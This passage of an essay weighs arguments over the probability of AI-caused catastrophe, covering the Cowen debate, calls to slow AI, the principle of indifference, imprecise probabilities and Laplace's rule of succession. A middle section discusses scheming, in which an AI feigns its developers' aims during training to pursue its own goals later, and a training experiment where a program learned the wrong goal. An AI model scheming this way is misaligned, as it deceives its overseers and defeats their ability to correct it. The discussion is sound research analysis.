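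Mowshowitz thinks most of the stories end badly. He expects that if people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can be copied, and somebody gives it a goal, it will take control of the future, whatever the details. He compares this to predicting, when humans first used fire, that they would multiply, dominate the earth and destroy much of what other animals need. That forecast would have been vague but right. His argument assumes that intelligence brings control and that such a system's goals would conflict with ours. The argument may be wrong, but finding out requires examining those assumptions, and Cowen declined to argue "on their chosen terms".

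Cowen could reply that Mowshowitz has argued himself into an illusion of predictability. There is some evidence that this kind of illusion occurs. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the outcome they had imagined was more likely. But the effect occurred with both candidates, so by itself it would also make optimists who dwell on good futures overconfident. Long study doesn't always make people gloomier either, since Tetlock's nuclear specialists were less worried about the use of a nuclear weapon than his generalists were. Mowshowitz says he almost never hears anyone argue from the fact that destruction is easier than creation.

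If worriers do have this bias, we should discount their estimates, but we then have to say by how much. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. If his figure is three times too high, the chance is still 11 per cent, which few people would call distant. Alexander asked Cowen for a number and suggested that "distant possibility" was vague enough to sound both modest and dismissive. Someone who follows Keynes can fairly refuse to give a number, but then has to give up "unlikely" too, because that word is also an estimate. I know of no way to be agnostic about AI's consequences and still be confident that extinction is unlikely.

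People have drawn forecasts from ignorance in this way before. Alexander says that people who had no idea when human-level AI would arrive used to conclude that it must be far off. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner applies this point to Cowen. A year before the essay, when the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky was saying that such systems might come soon, Cowen replied that forecasts of this kind made his head hurt. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that Cowen had changed his mind about the importance of recent progress by March 2023, but Cowen was now agnostic about the danger instead.

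### Is there a safe status quo?

Alexander's reply barely addresses the claim that refusing AI would not preserve the calm. He ends with a joke about it, saying that American society is superbly designed to strangle innovation and should now be allowed to do so. He had thought about the subject before, though. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, he had earlier listed reasons against a slowdown, beginning with the danger of losing an arms race. The editor who introduced Cowen (2023) in The Free Press, an online magazine, took its main point to be that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", so Alexander's reply missed what at least one sympathetic reader considered most important.

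Simple arithmetic shows what the claim contributes. Let p be the probability of disaster if we go ahead, q the probability if we hold back, L the loss in a disaster, and B the expected benefit of going ahead, leaving disasters aside. Going ahead then has the higher expected value if

B > (p − q) × L.

Suppose that L is 1,000 and B is 50. Then we should go ahead only if p − q is less than 0.05. If holding back were safe, p would have to be under 5 per cent. If holding back carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, say from a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, p could be anything under 9 per cent. So Cowen is right that the absence of a safe alternative makes going ahead easier to justify. But it raises the acceptable risk only by q, and to apply the formula we need at least a rough forecast of how p and q compare.

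Cowen's argument is strongest when holding back is more dangerous than going ahead. Mowshowitz gives an example, with figures he says he does not endorse, in which we have a 50 per cent chance of dying if America builds the most powerful AI quickly and a 75 per cent chance if China builds it instead. On those figures America should go ahead, although the odds are terrible, so the argument for action can succeed without assuming that disaster is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that we cannot learn from this argument what to expect, and that people should not treat a 50 per cent risk as undefined and therefore close to zero.

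Whether the calm is ending "anyway" depends on who is deciding. If one company stops, its rivals will probably carry on. The American government can restrain all the companies on its territory, but not those in China. Together, the American and Chinese governments could largely choose how fast AI advances. Cowen's argument therefore also assumes that they cannot agree, and in 2023 he supported this by citing the failures to revive the World Trade Organization and to end the war in Ukraine. Mowshowitz replied that assuming the worst about cooperation makes the race faster and less safe.

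Cowen has not moved much on this. The heading of his March 2026 column, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (Cowen, 2026), warns that America's enemies will not put brakes on AI even if America does. That summer he wrote in The Free Press that he had told a friend who asked what could stop or greatly slow AI, "Not much." By September, however, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported him. Their support for slowing down is far from an agreement to do so, but it weakens the assumption that the companies themselves will never want one. *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, starts from much the same ignorance as Cowen but concludes that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It also concedes that competition between companies and between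 countries makes this very difficult.

There may also be no way to slow AI down because people have not created one. *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes how little interest even people worried about AI had shown in slowing it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes" now, so that governments and companies could use them if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Cowen's claim that there is no way to stand still is not a reason against preparing a way to slow down later.

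Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted that "we're taking the plunge alright" but drew a different conclusion than Cowen did. He agreed that America must stay ahead of China and that the good from AI would probably outweigh the bad. But he expected AI to be a more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb, and he took his historical lesson from the early Cold War, when false alarms nearly started a nuclear war. People can want reliable control over nuclear weapons without predicting a particular accident, and he wanted the same control over AI. He proposed a very large research effort on alignment, with independent tests before any company released a powerful new model.

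Aschenbrenner's reply is harder for Cowen to dismiss than Alexander's, because it grants most of what Cowen says. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen had complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz offered no historical analysis and did not address China. (The complaint about China is fair to Alexander but less so to Mowshowitz.) Aschenbrenner did both, and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within twenty years at about 5 per cent. He recalls that in March 2020 Germany's health minister said covid was nothing to worry about and, about two days later, said it was inevitable. Both times, by Aschenbrenner's account, the minister concluded that there was nothing to do, but it may be worth reducing the harm from a disaster that cannot be avoided altogether.

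### The parallel with climate scepticism

Opponents of climate policy have used a similar argument. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate about global warming. The implied reasoning is that nobody knows how much the earth will warm, so we should not pay to prevent it. As with AI, the conclusion does not follow, because warming could be larger than expected as well as smaller.

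The climate and AI cases differ over the status quo. Carrying on as before adds carbon dioxide to the air every year and so changes the climate, yet people who oppose emission cuts because of uncertainty often treat it as the cautious choice. Cowen's claim that there is no standing still would count against them. Climate scientists also know which way emissions push the temperature, while people arguing about AI disagree about whether its effects will be good or bad overall.

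Some long-standing critics of environmental alarm also doubt the alarm about AI, without relying on agnosticism. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, recommends examining the supposed pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the numbers. It predicts that new risks will resemble old ones more than alarmed people suppose, but acknowledges that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI tools. This position is easier to test than Cowen's, because an opponent can point to a pathway the article missed.

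### Cowen's later forecasts

Cowen has made several predictions about AI since 2023. In May 2025, Cowen and Balwit (2025) published *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?* under a heading that predicted both unprecedented flourishing and a crisis about what it is to be a person. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported that Cowen expected a hard adjustment but not mass unemployment. In March 2026 Cowen also ranked the dangers. The biggest, according to a passage he quoted in *The AI arms race* (2026) on Marginal Revolution, is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

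He has even forecast how much AI will raise growth. A description of one of his talks, posted on New Savanna as *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), says that human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent a year. Over thirty years that would make the economy some 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. If he is right about the bottlenecks, they are a real reason to think sudden disaster less likely. But in 2023 he said that nobody was good at medium-term forecasts of this kind, and an effect this modest would make it odd to group AI with fire and fossil fuels.

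Cowen most recently challenged the worriers over their investments. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), on Marginal Revolution, he says they should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out only if the stock market falls very far. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone, in which case winning the bet would be no use. Cowen answers that most of the bad scenarios include an earlier catastrophe, when investors could still collect. Since few worriers buy such options, he suspects that deep down they don't believe AI will turn out so badly. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI had mostly advised him to buy, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. Cowen had already dismissed such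 purchases as easy bets, because shares tend to earn a normal return even for people whose theory is wrong.

The challenge has some force against anyone who thinks disaster is likely and close, but much less against someone who shares Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5 per cent over twenty years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.26 per cent a year, so a one-year option bought only for this purpose would have to pay nearly 400 times its price to break even, and more if some of the disasters came without a crash first. People do pay more than a fair price for insurance, but few would buy it on those terms. Options also expire on a fixed date, and a person who is alarmed because nobody can predict what AI will do doesn't know which date to choose.

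## Can a probability of disaster be derived from ignorance?

Calling a disaster "unlikely" is an estimate of its probability, and one old idea is that people who cannot predict what a technology will do can derive that estimate from their ignorance. Under the principle of indifference, we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour one. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* gives the example of a roulette wheel with 37 equally possible outcomes, each with a probability of 1/37.

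The principle of indifference assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. This is easy with roulette, where the numbered pockets are the possibilities, but a new technology has no fixed list. If one person lists two possibilities, disaster and no disaster, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. Another person who lists 100 scenarios, one of them a disaster, gets 1 per cent. A third who lists 60 kinds of disaster and adds "no disaster" as the 61st item gets 98 per cent. All three have followed the principle, and they all have the same information.

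Scott Alexander counted two possibilities, true and false, when he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a statement about which one is totally uncertain should get a probability of 50 per cent. That cannot be right for every such statement. If a hidden ball has a single colour and nobody has any idea what it is, "it is red", "it is blue" and "it is green" would each get 50 per cent. These add up to 150 per cent, but at most one of the statements can be true, so their probabilities cannot total more than 100 per cent.

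### The cube factory

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known example against the idea that there is always a natural list to find. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that a cube's edge is 1 cm or less? Schwarz works out the answers for edge length and volume in *Simplicity and indifference*, and one can do the same for the area of a face.

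| Quantity treated as evenly spread | Full range | Range for cubes with edges up to 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The question is the same in each row, since a cube with a 1 cm edge also has a volume of 1 cm³. Only the description changes, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one description to another.

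The same problem arises with quantities that matter for policy. Suppose we knew only that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by between 1 and 10 degrees (the real evidence is much better). If we spread the probability evenly over that range, the chance of more than 5 degrees is 5/9, or 56 per cent. But the warming is inversely proportional to the extra heat the earth sends into space for each degree it warms. If we spread the probability evenly over that quantity instead, the chance is (1/5 − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10), or 11 per cent.

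The principle still has defenders. Williamson (2018) argues on practical grounds that anyone who wants to minimise the worst expected loss should follow it. Under Tetlock's scoring formula, for example, a forecast of 50 per cent receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 10 per cent receives 0.81 if the disaster occurs. So 50 per cent is the cautious answer to a yes-or-no question. But if there are 100 scenarios on the list, the same reasoning gives each of them 1 per cent, so the probability again depends on who wrote the list.

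### Counting scenarios and counting goals

Tyler Cowen's argument for reassurance depends on a long list of imaginable futures for AI. "All the possibilities are distant, I cannot stress that enough," he wrote. In Alexander's parody about a starship, killing everyone is one of a hundred possible reasons for the visit, so anyone who thinks of another hundred harmless reasons, such as buying uranium, can halve the estimated probability of disaster.

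Some people who are alarmed about AI also argue by counting, but they count goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a few of them are compatible with our survival, so it will probably have one that isn't.

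The best-known criticism concerns a narrower argument of this kind, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in his report *Scheming AIs*. The report asks whether an AI might pretend during training to share its developers' aims so that it could pursue its own later. The argument is that an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending would serve nearly all of them. So there are "more" schemers, and we should expect training to produce one.

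Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. An astronomical number of functions give the right answer for those 992 pairs and arbitrary answers for the rest. A function picked at random from these would get about one new sum in 20,000 right, but real networks do far better. They do so even though bad networks also exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and found them close to the good networks that ordinary training reaches.

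Belrose and Pope conclude that training is not equally likely to produce everything that fits the examples, so we can't predict its result by counting the possibilities. They attribute the mistake to the principle of indifference, which seems right for coins and dice only because people make them to be fair. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to whatever explains the other quantities. (In the climate example this would favour 11 per cent, because the heat loss explains the warming.) If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, one could then still count goals. Belrose and Pope answer that "goal" is only a convenient summary of how a system behaves, a view many philosophers would dispute.

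Two alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, replied that one should count the settings of a network's internal numbers rather than the functions, which avoids the absurd result. A simple function leaves many of those numbers free to take any value, so many more settings produce it than produce a complex one, and this count correctly predicts that networks learn addition. One commenter argued that the count does not give the same reassurance about an AI's goals. Addition is the simple function that fits the examples, but an AI with almost any goal, however simple, would also give the right answers in training if it understood that it had to. The argument therefore assumes an AI that can already plan and understands its own situation, and the commenter agreed that without this assumption the counting is negligible evidence.

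This is a good reply to the comparison with addition, but it leaves unclear what counting the possibilities adds. Another commenter gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. When some possibilities are much more probable than others, our conclusion depends on those probabilities, and we learn little from the number of possibilities. The same commenter described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The program learned to run right and ignore the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those games. The fix was easy, but the researchers had to know which two goals the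 program might confuse.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this style of argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. Training doesn't pick networks at random, just as evolution doesn't pick proteins at random. The comparison is less helpful for schemers, because selection favours proteins that work, while training rewards any network that behaves well during training, including a schemer.

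Belrose and Pope put the probability that AI systems will spontaneously start to scheme at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The failure of the counting argument can't support that figure, because removing a bad reason to expect something is not evidence against it. The figure has to rest on their other claims, which they state only briefly. At least one of these is about how training works. They say that training favours functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing an opportunity. Carlsmith himself relies more on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which is simply that the possibility of a schemer deserves real weight because there seem to be lots of ways to get one. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

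### How the list changes people's estimates

The choice of list also affects the probabilities given by people who have never heard of the principle of indifference. The psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with pairs of equivalent questions. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Across a group of such questions, 49 per cent of answers to the second wording were the equal share (1/7 in the weather question), compared with 19 per cent of answers to the first. The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. After reading part of a letter of recommendation, people gave a job applicant a median chance of 40 per cent with one wording and 23 per cent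 with the other.

These experiments were small, with 20 to 74 people for each wording. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the estimates, though it was weaker. They did not consistently find it in the experiment where people chose between gambles, so it is less clear that the wording of a question changes what people do.

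Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the same bias in the way risk analysts usually collect estimates, which is to give someone a list of events and ask for the probability of each. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce the bias, treats a judgment as a mixture of two parts. In a simple version,

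judged probability = w × s + (1 − w) × 1/n,

where s is the probability that the person's evidence supports, n is the number of events on the list and w is the weight he gives to the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 2 per cent and w is 0.7. If the list has two items, he will say 16 per cent, and if it has 100 he will say 1.7 per cent. A survey that asks experts whether AI will cause a catastrophe, yes or no, may therefore get a higher figure than one that offers them a long list of outcomes.

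Cowen's complaint was that people who argue at length about AI talk themselves into pessimism. The most relevant research is by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who found that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

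where s is how much support each description brings to mind. If we "unpack" a description into particular cases, it usually gains support. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", though the two are the same. They might do this because they take the extra detail as a hint from the experimenter. Tversky and Koehler tested that by having people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could take a random digit for a hint, but the estimates still added up to more than 100 per cent.

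Suppose a person gives "disaster" a support of 1 and "no disaster" a support of 4, and so puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent. If an evening of reading about engineered plagues, runaway machines and accidental wars raises the support for disaster to 1.5, his estimate rises to 27 per cent, although he has learned nothing new. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, studied the other half of this effect, in which alternatives lose support when people lump them together as "everything else". So Cowen has a point about anyone who describes ten catastrophes in detail and covers every other future with "or things go fine".

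But unpacking good outcomes should make them seem more likely too. If the same person spends the next evening reading about cured diseases, cheap energy and shorter working weeks, and the support for "no disaster" rises from 4 to 6, his estimate of the chance of disaster returns to 1.5/7.5, or 20 per cent. If he had read only about the good outcomes, it would have fallen to 14 per cent. Cowen's explanation of pessimism therefore also depends on his claim that disasters are easier to describe, which these experiments don't test. The effect also doesn't always occur. Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's estimates of separate possibilities sometimes add up to too little rather than too much.

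The estimate a person made before thinking in detail may also be inaccurate. Someone asked in 1925 about the "possible harms" of a new petrol might not have thought of lead building up slowly in city air, and would have given it no weight until a person like Henderson mentioned it. The experiments show that long lists of disasters raise people's estimates, but not that the original estimates were high enough. A sensible precaution is to describe good and bad outcomes in equal detail and see how much the estimate changes. If it changes a lot, the person didn't have a stable estimate to begin with.

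### Holding several probabilities at once

Perhaps we should not expect a single number from somebody who has no idea. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a person whose evidence is incomplete or ambiguous should hold a set of probabilities, containing every assignment the evidence does not rule out. One advantage is that a set can show how much evidence supports an estimate. Somebody who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got about 5,000 heads has good reason to put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but somebody who knows nothing about a question might also say 50 per cent, and the number alone would not show the difference. The set can be narrow for the coin and wide for the other question.

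Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems a natural estimate of the probability that the next thing will be toothpaste, because there are no statistics about such bags and no symmetry that would justify applying the principle of indifference. Little evidence doesn't always mean a wide range, though. Almost nobody knows whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but a probability of 50 per cent is clearly about right, since odd and even numbers alternate.

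The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a person who holds a set of probabilities updates each one separately when new evidence arrives. Suppose his range for a disaster is 10 to 80 per cent, and he then sees a warning sign that is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, his range becomes 25 to 92 per cent. But if he starts with everything from 0 to 100 per cent, the range stays the same whatever he sees, because evidence of this kind can't move a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the range also includes values so close to 0 or 1 that they barely move. A person who has no idea in this sense can't learn from experience, so anyone who expects to change his mind as a technology develops must already have ruled out some probabilities.

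Roger White uses a coin example to argue against such sets. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post about one of his talks, presents the argument as a case for the old answer of 1/2. In his example, you have no clue whether a claim, p, is true. A friend who knows the truth takes a fair coin and writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He hides the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it. It lands with "p" showing. You now know that p is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so your probabilities for p and for heads must be equal. The probability of heads was 1/2, and seeing "p" seems to give you no evidence about whether the coin landed heads. So the probability of p must now be 1/2. But seeing "p" gave you no evidence about p either, so its probability should have been 1/2 before the toss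 too.

Joyce answers that your probability for heads should spread out to match your range for p. This is odd, because you know that the coin is fair. It is odder still because you know in advance that you will end up with the wide range whichever side shows. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that this conflicts with van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, if you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today.

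White's argument may prove too much. You can play the game with "the ball is red", "the ball is blue" and "the ball is green", and get 1/2 each time. White can reply that you do have a clue in these cases, because you know that there are several colours. But then the argument gives 1/2 only when the evidence for and against p is evenly balanced, and somebody would have to show that balance before applying the argument to a disaster.

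Elga's own objection uses a pair of bets. Suppose your probability for rain is anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. You know in advance that you will be offered bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and straight afterwards bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet if p is the probability of rain, the expected value of bet A in dollars is 15 − 25p, which runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5 over your range, and that of bet B is 25p − 10, which runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. It seems that you may reasonably refuse each bet, even though refusing both means turning down a certain $5.

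One could avoid the problem by always betting on the midpoint, 45 per cent, but Elga points out that this brings back the precise number that the range was meant to avoid. He also rejects rules that make a person's later choices fit the earlier ones. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that he assumes too much about rational choice and that someone with a set of probabilities can make sensible decisions in sequence. In this example, a cautious person who judges each option by its lowest expected value can look ahead and see that if she takes bet A, she will then want bet B. Taking both makes the $5 certain, so she takes A. The first correction in Elga's (2012) *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* concerns what he had said about a cautious rule of this kind. How to act on a set of probabilities needs separate treatment, but the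 bets do not show that holding one is irrational.

Giving a range instead of a single probability does not remove the bias caused by listing possibilities. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people who give a lower and an upper probability are still influenced by the number of possibilities a question suggests.

Even if Elga's view is correct, it does not let anyone derive a single probability of disaster from ignorance. He holds that a perfectly rational person has precise probabilities, but he explicitly allows that the same evidence may permit more than one precise answer. Two people who know equally little about a technology could then put the chance of disaster at 2 per cent and 50 per cent without either being irrational. On Joyce's view, both figures would belong to the set, along with those in between. Someone with that set is not entitled to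 say that disaster is nearly impossible, or that it is as likely as not, without evidence that rules out the rest of the range. For new technologies, people most often look for such evidence in the record of earlier ones.

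## Does the survival of earlier technologies make the next one safe?

People have invented many technologies, and none has killed everyone. This is the best evidence for reassurance, and Cowen relied on it. We can also use this track record to estimate the risk numerically, which we couldn't do from ignorance alone.

### From a clean record to a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a run of past cases into a probability for the next one. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance p of the event, that the trials are otherwise independent, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event has happened r times in m trials, the probability that it happens next time is, as Zabell (1989) sets it out,

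∫ p^(r+1) (1 − p)^(m−r) dp / ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(m−r) dp = (r + 1) / (m + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession.

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture. None of them wiped out humanity, so r is 0 and m is 100, and the rule gives the next invention a 1/102 chance of doing so, or just under 1 per cent. With no record, the rule would give 1/2, which is about fifty times higher.

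The rule is less reassuring over many trials. After n survivals, the probability of surviving the next k trials is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1). After 100 survivals, the probability of surviving another 100 inventions is therefore 101/201, or about 50 per cent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* shows that, in general, a run of n survivals has an even chance of lasting at least another n + 1 trials.

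We can also drop Laplace's starting assumption and ask how large p, the risk per invention, could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of a hundred survivals in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out a risk much above 3 per cent per invention. Losing 3 per cent of flights would be unacceptable for an airline, but a hundred safe flights would barely be enough to rule out that rate.

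Laplace used his rule to calculate, from 5,000 years of sunrises, odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that even in his time he should have thought "always" and "never" more likely than any particular frequency in between. His rule assumes that all frequencies are equally likely. After n trials without an event, it gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + k + 1) that the next k trials will also pass without it. This approaches zero as k grows, so however long the record, the rule gives a probability of zero to the claim that the event will never happen.

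*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an alternative to Laplace's approach, proposed by the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane in 1932, that gives "never" a positive probability. Suppose we start with a probability of 1/2 that no invention can ever destroy humanity, and spread the other half evenly over all possible values of p, the chance that any one invention does, as Laplace did. After humanity has survived a hundred inventions, the probability of "never" is 101/102, and the chance that the next invention kills everyone is 1/102 × 1/102, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about a hundredth of the figure Laplace's method gives for the same record, because the two methods start from different assumptions.

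The figure also depends on what we count. If the next decade brings ten major inventions, the rule gives a 9 per cent chance that one of them ends humanity. If we instead count the roughly 10,000 years since agriculture began, the chance for the next decade is 0.1 per cent. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) offers a correction for events spread over time, so that counting in months or years gives the same result, but no such correction can settle whether to count years or inventions.

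### Is the next invention like the others?

Laplace's rule treats the next invention as a random draw from the same pool as the first hundred. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that we would consider the same record equally probable in any order. This is reasonable for coin tosses, but for inventions it would mean having no more reason to worry about the hydrogen bomb than about the plough.

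Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains that the order matters because people build more powerful things as they understand the world better, and their power to do harm grows along with their power to do good. Probably nobody in 1900 could have killed everyone, even deliberately. If no invention up to then had that power, surviving those inventions is no evidence that we would survive one that does. Suppose that only five inventions so far have had it (the figure is invented). The rule of succession then gives the next such invention a 1/7 (14 per cent) chance of killing everyone, and the upper bound rises from 3 per cent to 45.

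Experience with earlier explosives misled at least one expert about the atomic bomb. Nielsen quotes Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy did know explosives, but nothing in his experience suggested that two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

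The mathematician John von Neumann took a more hopeful view of the record. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them. But he also wrote that people used to absorb the effects of faster technology by spreading them over a larger area. By his own account, humanity had lost this means of getting through such tests, because the effects now reached the whole earth.

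Some of the hundred trials are also unfinished. Someone counting in 1970 would have listed CFCs among the harmless inventions. Nuclear weapons and fossil fuels are still in use, so we can say only that they have not killed everyone yet. The effects of an old invention like the plough have had thousands of years to appear, but those of recent inventions, which resemble the next one most, have had the least time.

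### Which record counts?

Even if the past is a guide, we have to decide which part of it to use. A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and runners, and each has a different death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, though people usually see it as a difficulty for those who define probability as frequency.

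Alexander compared the hundred inventions with the more intelligent species that, by his account, wiped out their predecessors. He counts about a dozen cases in the human line, such as *Homo erectus* replacing *Homo habilis*. For twelve cases out of twelve, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 13/14, or 93 per cent, that the next such species would do the same. An AI more intelligent than people would be an invention and arguably also a successor, so the risk is 1 per cent based on the record of inventions and 93 per cent based on the record of species.

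The second class also has weaknesses. No earlier species built its successor or had any say in what it would be like. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *habilis* and *erectus* lived in the same region for almost half a million years, so it seems that neither quickly exterminated the other. Some of the species counted as victims may have evolved into the ones that replaced them, and nearly all species die out eventually, whether or not they have a cleverer rival. These weaknesses make the 93 per cent figure less trustworthy, as the growing power of technology does for the 1 per cent figure.

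Contributors to the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say that the only way to win is not to play. Alexander concludes, more mildly, that using base rates is no easier than any other approach, because one has to argue for one class over another, and that Cowen had not done so. A single new technology is an individual case, whereas an insurer can test its choice of classes against thousands of later claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical tools can reduce the problem by such testing across many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

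### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, he and van der Merwe write that most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial, the rest have been various shades of grey, and none has been black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. They count nuclear weapons as grey, and think we were lucky that the weapons turned out to be hard to make. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial effort. If it had needed only things that anyone can buy, a few angry people could have destroyed a city whenever they liked.

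If 5 per cent of the balls were black, the chance of a hundred harmless draws would be 0.6 per cent, so we can be fairly sure that the share is lower. If 1 per cent were black, the chance would be 37 per cent, so a harmless record would be unsurprising. The record therefore gives us little basis for telling an urn with 1 per cent black balls from an urn with none. The difference matters because, with 1 per cent, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next hundred draws is 63 per cent.

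The urn analogy is not evidence that any black balls exist. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure by which a small group could do catastrophic damage, but he says he is not giving a detailed argument for this. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of how much potential is hidden in matter. Exchangeability can also fail in a reassuring direction, because drawing one ball may make the remaining ones safer. Vaccines, for example, have made some biological accidents less dangerous than they would have been in 1900.

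### Does surviving bias the record?

A more radical objection to the record is that if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so people will find a record with no extinction however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this idea mainly for natural disasters. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that no survivor could observe.

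Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and leaves humanity a 10 per cent chance of survival. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets with no eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their own histories. This factor grows as the eruption gets deadlier, and they conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that nobody could survive.

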